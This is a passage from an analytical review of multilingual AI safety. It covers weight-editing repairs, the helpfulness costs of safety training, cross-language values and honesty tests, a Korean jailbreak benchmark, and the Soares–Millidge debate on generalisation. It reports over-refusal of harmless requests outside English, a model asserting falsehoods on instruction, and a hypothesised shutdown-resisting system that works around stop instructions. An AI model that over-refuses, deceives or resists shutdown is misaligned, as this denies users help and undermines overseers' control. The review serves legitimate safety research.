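LASA also links the geometric explanation to unequal pretraining data. Across the Qwen2.5 family, the classifier detected harm in Swahili more accurately in models with higher Swahili exam scores, though the gains shrank as scores rose. Yang and colleagues fitted a three-parameter curve that explained nearly all the variation (R² of 0.988), but a close fit is easier to achieve with few model sizes. Larger models are also better at most things, so the correlation can't show that Swahili text in particular improved detection. It does suggest that a model has to understand a language fairly well before this kind of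 repair can work in it.

### Editing the weights directly

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* describes a repair without gradual training. The method identifies neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests, and changes only their weights. The change is meant to make harmful requests in low-resource languages produce the same pattern in these neurons as harmful requests in English.

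Let *X* contain the inputs to a layer for harmful requests in low-resource languages, and *D* the difference between the English pattern and the one the model currently produces. The method looks for a change in the weights, Δ*W*, that minimises:

‖*X* Δ*W* − *D*‖² + γ ‖*X*_harmless Δ*W*‖² + λ ‖Δ*W*‖²

The first term reduces the difference from English, the second penalises any effect on harmless requests, and the third keeps the change small. Because every term is a squared distance, the best Δ*W* can be calculated in one step from a small set of example requests.

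The change must also be low-rank, meaning that it combines only a few directions, which stops it from fitting quirks of the examples. In Llama 3.2 1B, a rank of 4 left an average unsafe-response rate of 15.4%, and a rank of 512 left 16.2%. A simple adjustment therefore captures nearly all of the benefit, but much of the problem remains. These are the unsafe-response rates on 313 machine-translated requests:

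| Model | English before | English after | Bengali before | Bengali after | Hebrew before | Hebrew after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9% | 1.3% | 35.1% | 20.8% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.5% | 4.5% | 50.2% | 35.8% | 31.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.1% | 1.0% | 31.3% | 19.2% | 15.3% | 7.7% |

The edit was supposed to bring other languages closer to English. It made Qwen2.5 3B safer in Bengali, but English improved just as much, so the gap between them stayed at about 31 points. As with MPO, some of the gain probably comes from making the model more likely to refuse in general.

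The researchers argue that harm signals in low-resource languages point in the wrong direction. If so, an edit that corrects the direction should help most in languages that share few safety neurons with English. But in both Qwen models, the unsafe-response rate fell by a smaller proportion in Bengali than in English, and in Llama it rose slightly in Hebrew. These results give the argument little support, though they don't refute it, because a linear change calculated from a few examples may be too crude to correct the direction fully.

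Combining the edit with MPO worked better than either alone in most cases. In Qwen2.5 7B, the Bengali rate fell to 8.0% with MPO alone and to 3.5% with both. This suggests the two repairs do somewhat different things, though combining them could produce the same result if both just made the model more likely to refuse in general.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) instead attributes the gap to activations for harmful and harmless requests being too close together in low-resource languages. If any of these methods succeeds, it is still hard to tell whether the signal was misdirected or weak, because an edit that moves harmful Bengali requests towards the English pattern, while leaving harmless ones where they are, both corrects the direction and widens the separation.

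### What the repairs cost

In most cases, the repairs lowered exam scores little or not at all. MPO lowered Llama's average multilingual exam score from 45.4% to 44.7%, and weight editing lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 49.4% to 49.2%. With the consistency loss, Qwen's score on a 14-language exam fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. Stricter ways of aligning the languages lowered Qwen's score more. It fell to 45.9% when Bu and colleagues instead maximised the cosine similarity of every pair of languages. Applying the loss in the middle-to-late layers did less damage than applying it in the final layer, but also improved safety less.

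Exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so these scores could miss a large rise in wrongful refusals. *Who Pays More for Safety?*, which compares models with and without their refusal direction, looks for this kind of cost in four larger open models. It measures the effects of the developers' own safety training, not of any repair. Both versions of each model answered 300 harmless requests that look harmful, in English and in translation, and GPT-5 mini judged which answer was more helpful. The safety cost is the win rate of the version without refusals:

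| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in five other languages | Difference in points | Difference for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

The researchers conclude that safety training consistently reduces helpfulness more for people who use languages other than English, but this is true of only two of the four models. The average difference is negligible in Llama and reversed in Qwen3. The researchers' word "cost" is also misleading for Gemma. A rate of 50% would mean that the two versions were equally helpful, so Gemma with its safety training intact was judged more helpful in every language, though by a smaller margin outside English.

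Among the five languages in the averages, Thai had the largest extra loss in Gemma (21 points) and Arabic had the largest in Qwen2.5 (13 points). French and Ukrainian were also tested. Ukrainian lost more than any of the five in Gemma, at about 27 points, and French lost the most in Llama, at about 10. Far more text exists in French than in Thai or Ukrainian, and Meta prepared French fine-tuning data, so a shortage of data doesn't explain Llama's result.

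Weak language skills are unlikely to explain why the version without refusals wins more often outside English, because each model is compared with a version of itself in the same language. If Gemma's Thai is poor, it is poor in both versions. Removing the refusal direction could still have damaged some languages more than others, and tests of general ability showed that in Gemma it did slightly more damage outside English than in English. But that damage would make the version without refusals win less often in those languages.

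They also repeated the comparison on ordinary requests that don't look harmful. The extra penalty outside English fell from 19.3 points to 6.2 in Gemma and from 10.9 to −0.1 in Qwen2.5. Most of the penalty therefore arises on requests near the boundary of what the model will refuse.

Wrongful refusals account for much of the cost on the hardest set of harmless requests. This table compares them with unsafe answers to MultiJail requests:

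| Language | Gemma 3, harmless refused | Gemma 3, unsafe responses | Qwen2.5 72B, harmless refused | Qwen2.5 72B, unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22% | 5.4% | 12% | 6.7% |
| Chinese | 37% | 7.9% | 25% | 4.4% |
| Vietnamese | 53% | 8.3% | 26% | 9.2% |
| Arabic | 46% | 8.3% | 25% | 3.2% |
| Korean | 33% | 5.7% | 25% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 41% | 3.5% | 16% | 3.2% |

Neither model is much less safe outside English. Both look slightly safer in Thai, and Qwen2.5 also does in Chinese, Arabic and Korean. But both refuse more harmless requests in every non-English language in the table, often about twice as many as in English. A lower refusal threshold would explain Qwen2.5's results in Arabic, where it gives fewer unsafe answers than in English but refuses more harmless requests. It can't explain Gemma's results in Vietnamese, where unsafe answers and wrongful refusals are both more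 common than in English. That pattern fits a model that distinguishes less well between harmful and harmless requests, as Balani and Panda found in smaller models. The differences in unsafe answers are only a few points and could be due to chance, but the differences in wrongful refusals are mostly too large for that.

On the two easier sets, wrongful refusals were rarer and explained little of the loss in helpfulness. The safety-trained models usually answered, but gave fewer practical details or a narrower range of information.

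The researchers also trained two versions of Qwen3 8B from its base model, to avoid relying on the removal of refusals. Both received the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One then received 20,000 more ordinary multilingual examples, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. English safety training thus reduced helpfulness most in English, as we would expect if its effects, good and bad, carry over only partly to other languages.

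## Other trained behaviours and the wider claim about safety training

Besides training models to refuse harmful requests, developers train them to be honest, to warn people about risks and to give balanced answers to disputed questions. If English training carries over only partly, these behaviours should vary with language too. Refusals are easy to count, and a model has no good reason to help with a burglary in one language but not in another. Differences in the other behaviours are harder to judge, because a warmer answer in Hindi than in English may just reflect Hindi norms of politeness.

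### Values in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and on the 20 languages people use most with Claude. A Claude model marked each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, as present or absent in Claude's responses. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and arranged values that tend to occur together along four axes:

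| Axis | Claude leans towards the first in | Claude leans towards the second in |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Candour here means openness about errors and uncertainty, and execution means a polished, confident answer.

Claude was more cautious in English than in any other language, as we would expect if English safety training carried over incompletely. But caution, the axis closest to refusal, varied less across languages than warmth and candour did. These were also ordinary conversations, in which caution would usually mean giving an unprompted warning rather than refusing to help with a crime.

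The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments. It adds that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, although it was one of the models under study, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in them. If Sonnet labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, for example, part of the difference comes from the labelling.

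Anthropic doesn't know why the values differ. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or that some languages have an unusual share of certain kinds of text, such as professional writing. Arabic and Hindi have less web text than English and Russian, so a shortage of data could explain the results for warmth, but so could a difference in the kind of text.

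Anthropic also hasn't decided how much of this variation it wants. In its example, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each ask for comments on the same business plan and form different views of how good it is. That would be a failure if the Hindi speaker got a less accurate assessment, but perhaps not if they got the same assessment in a kinder tone. The four axes can't distinguish these cases.

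### Honesty and disputed questions

Honesty about facts has a clearer standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in 12 languages that uses questions from ECLeKTic, but only in the language of the Wikipedia article behind each one. The model therefore doesn't have to carry a fact from one language to another. It does have to admit when it doesn't know, because the main measure penalises wrong answers:

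net score = share answered correctly − share answered incorrectly

Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning had the highest net score of the models tested. Raising its reasoning effort produced more correct answers but a slightly lower net score, so the number of wrong answers must have risen even more.

This ranking of models doesn't show whether honesty carries across languages, because the net score combines honesty with knowledge. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 English questions right and 10 wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 30. In Hebrew it gets 40 right and 15 wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 45. Its net score falls from 50 to 25. But in both languages it gives a wrong answer to a quarter of the questions it doesn't get right (10 of 40 and 15 of 60), so it is about as honest in Hebrew as in English but knows less.

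The ECLeKTic questions also don't pressure a model to say something it knows to be false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert falsehoods it judged fairly harmless more often than recent Claude models did. Repeating that test in several languages would give a closer parallel to refusal, because the model would know the truth and have to resist an instruction to deny it.

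Anthropic found a clear difference between languages on political questions. When asked about countries that restrict political speech, earlier Claude models sometimes answered differently in the local language than in English. The local-language answers often followed the government's position more closely and gave less of the information that contradicts it, though Anthropic saw no outright falsehoods in them.

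To measure this, Anthropic asked controversial questions in both languages and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each answer from 1 (opposed to the government's position) to 10 (full agreement). The ratings differed much more between languages for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 than for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked in Chinese whether Tibet is part of China, Sonnet 4.5 just said yes and offered information on history, culture and tourism. Opus 4.5 also gave the view of the Tibetan government-in-exile.

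Anthropic attributes the improvement to targeted training, although that training is not the only difference between the Opus models and the other two. The gap also widened slightly from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested only four countries, chosen because earlier models had shown a strong effect there, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

Chinese is a high-resource language, so the answer about Tibet is more likely to come from what people write about Tibet in Chinese, much of it under censorship, than from a shortage of text. If so, the model learned a different pattern of answers from Chinese text, and the training meant to make its answers balanced did not fully override it.

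### The same request in a Korean setting

A request's setting can also move to another country while its language stays the same. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested changes in both language and setting with 1,235 jailbreak prompts about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information. For the 670 prompts that referred to particular places or institutions, native Korean speakers helped produce four versions, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (the United States or South Korea). For example, Groom Lake, a US military site, became the Anheung test site. The other 565 prompts had no local references, so only their language changed.

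Three AI judges compared each answer with a list of harmful details, each weighted from 1 to 3 by severity:

risk score = 100 × (total weight of the details present) / (total weight of the details listed)

A refusal scores 0. If the list has three details weighted 3, 2 and 1, an answer with only the last two gets 50.

The 14 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and four Korean models, but no current frontier model. Switching from English to Korean lowered the risk score by an average of 10 points, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by 4. In English, every model scored lower with the Korean setting. If safety training had depended on familiar American names, changing the setting should have raised the scores. Localised wording made little difference to the internal harm signal in African languages either.

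A lower risk score doesn't necessarily mean more restraint. A model that has less information about Anheung than about Groom Lake will supply fewer harmful details about it, however readily it complies. Lee and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 models still scored lower in Korean when refusals were left out, and concluded that the answers themselves were less harmful. Weaker knowledge or poorer Korean would produce the same result, though most of the Korean-built models also scored lower in Korean, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often, so part of the apparent safety was overcaution.

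The jailbreaks may also have worked less well in Korean. Testers had refined them against American models, and translation can spoil wording chosen for its effect. So the researchers removed the manipulative wording and left one or two plain sentences. With the jailbreaks, switching to Korean had lowered the risk score by 4.0 points in closed models and 13.7 in open ones. With plain requests, closed models still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, but five open models complied 6.0 points more often.

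The open models therefore did have the familiar safety gap, but the jailbreaks had hidden it. The closed models had the opposite gap, as some commercial configurations did on MultiJail. Lee and colleagues mention two other Korean benchmarks, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, in which culturally adapted requests got harmful answers more often. Those benchmarks used newly written or generated requests, whereas *ROK-FORTRESS* kept the intent fixed and replaced the names, so the type of adaptation evidently matters.

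### Why capabilities might generalise further than alignment

Some researchers make the much broader prediction that as AI systems become more capable, their abilities will extend to new situations further than their alignment (their tendency to pursue what people intended). In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system becomes very good at things far outside its training and its alignment fails to keep up.

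His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it produced desires for food and sex that served this end at the time. Their descendants could also do things their ancestors had never been selected for, such as landing on the moon. But when humans became able to reason about passing on their genes, they did not adopt it as their goal, and instead invented contraception and kept enjoying good food.

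Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic underlies them all, but that nothing similar pulls a system's goals towards those its developers had in mind. Greater capability could even undo earlier training. A system can achieve almost any goal more fully if it stays switched on, so one that reasons well may find reasons to resist shutdown, even if it once accepted it.

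*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the interpretability company Goodfire, adds an argument about how models correct mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly learns that the answers to problems with logarithms usually start with the digit 2. When it designs a bridge, its figures will contradict one another or its code will fail, so it has a reason to find the error. Training meant to make the model kind might also teach it to want people to depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but the desire doesn't make any calculation fail, so whether the model tries to change it depends on what the model already values.

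A more modest idea, which Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation in a 2023 study of jailbreaks, is closer to the research on languages. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to handle some kinds of request without having learned to refuse the harmful ones. This doesn't require a hidden goal or a sudden leap in ability. It predicts a safety gap wherever a model understands a language well but its safety training doesn't cover that language. GPT-4o mini's results in Yoruba fit this prediction.

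### The argument that alignment generalises further

Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He claims that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so good judgement should generalise further than the ability to act. As support, he points out that checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, that young children know what they want long before they can get it, and that reward models are often small additions to a much larger model. He also argues that language models learn a great deal about human values in pretraining because people constantly discuss those values.

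He also argues that uncertainty does less damage to judgement than to capability, because a system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, while a system unsure how to reach a goal may have to experiment. However, this kind of caution can also make models refuse more harmless requests, as the Korean results show.

The weak point in Millidge's argument is that a system can judge an outcome correctly without acting on that judgement. Soares says in advance that a model's good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how training instils values, and warns that a strong system may exploit a weaker reward model's mistakes. So the two are partly addressing different questions, since Millidge is mainly concerned with whether systems will understand human values and Soares with what they will pursue.

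Research on refusal across languages can measure separately whether a model recognises a harmful request and whether it refuses, at least in small open models. Aziz and colleagues could use the models' activations to tell blunt harmful requests from harmless ones in many languages where the models seldom refused. This fits Millidge's view that judgement carries over widely, but it also shows that good judgement isn't enough to make a model refuse. Judgement doesn't always carry over, either. In *The Language Barrier*, a reward model did no better than chance in low-resource languages, and Balani and Panda's classifier was close to chance in Amharic when the harmless requests looked harmful.

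Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces much of the disagreement to assumptions about how independently AI systems will work. Human knowledge grows because people generate ideas, select the ones that hold up and build on them. An AI system that did all this alone would keep discovering options its developers had never considered, and its trained motives might not handle them well. If people took part in every step, they could say what they wanted as each new option appeared.

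Byrnes agrees with critics of Soares that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He instead imagines a designer who gives early humans carefully chosen drives, leaves them alone for 100,000 years and returns to find ice cream, video games and contraception. The drives still work, but people satisfy them in ways the designer never expected. Byrnes thinks it is important that developers can supervise their systems much more closely than that. He remains mostly pessimistic because he expects people to build systems that learn without close supervision.

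He also argued in early 2025 that the behaviour of existing models couldn't settle the question, because they didn't yet accumulate knowledge independently in this way. Later models may do so more.

### How well language tests the wider claim

Translation is a useful test because it changes the form of a request while keeping its meaning roughly fixed, so researchers can check a model's understanding and restraint on the same request. Most other changes, such as moving from essay writing to long computer tasks, also alter the difficulty and the possible harm.

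In tests by Tam and colleagues, reasoning in English greatly improved models' Swahili mathematics but did not make them safer in Swahili. This fits the argument about self-correction, since a wrong sum can lead to a contradiction that the model can detect as it reasons, whereas a harmful answer can be internally consistent. But the models gave few unsafe responses in Swahili to begin with, so there was little room for improvement.

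However, ordinary engineering can narrow many of the gaps. Adding refusals in the missing languages nearly eliminated harmful answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and resetting the threshold restored many refusals in smaller models. This suggests that much of the gap reflects what developers left out of training. Soares's prediction concerns situations nobody foresaw, whereas developers can list the world's languages and test each one.

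Someone who shares Soares's view could reply that these repairs worked only because researchers already knew where to look. Nobody can test every dialect, mix of languages, unusual script and invented code that a request might use. This is a fair point about mismatched generalisation, but it doesn't show that a model's goals will change as it becomes more capable.

The models that are least safe in English, or equally safe in several languages, count against any claim that capabilities always generalise further, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that capabilities often do so when developers take no special care. Capabilities can also fail to generalise, as happened with the invented facts about companies like Cultramive. Soares could reply that his argument concerns general reasoning, not isolated facts, but exam scores depend partly on such facts, so they would then be an imperfect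 measure of the capabilities he has in mind.

The most serious difficulty is that developers train models to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful ones, apparently mostly in English in both cases. When a model helpfully answers a harmful request in Yoruba, its training to follow instructions has carried over from English but its training to refuse has not. The gap is therefore partly between two trained behaviours, and not simply between capability and alignment.

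Testing Soares's claim would require evidence about goals. Researchers could give a model the same long task in English and in Yoruba, confirm that it understood both versions, and tell it partway through to stop. If it stopped in English but repeatedly worked around the instruction in Yoruba, that would match his prediction much more closely than a missing refusal does. But the model would still be using abilities it already had, whereas Soares predicts that alignment will fail as new abilities emerge.
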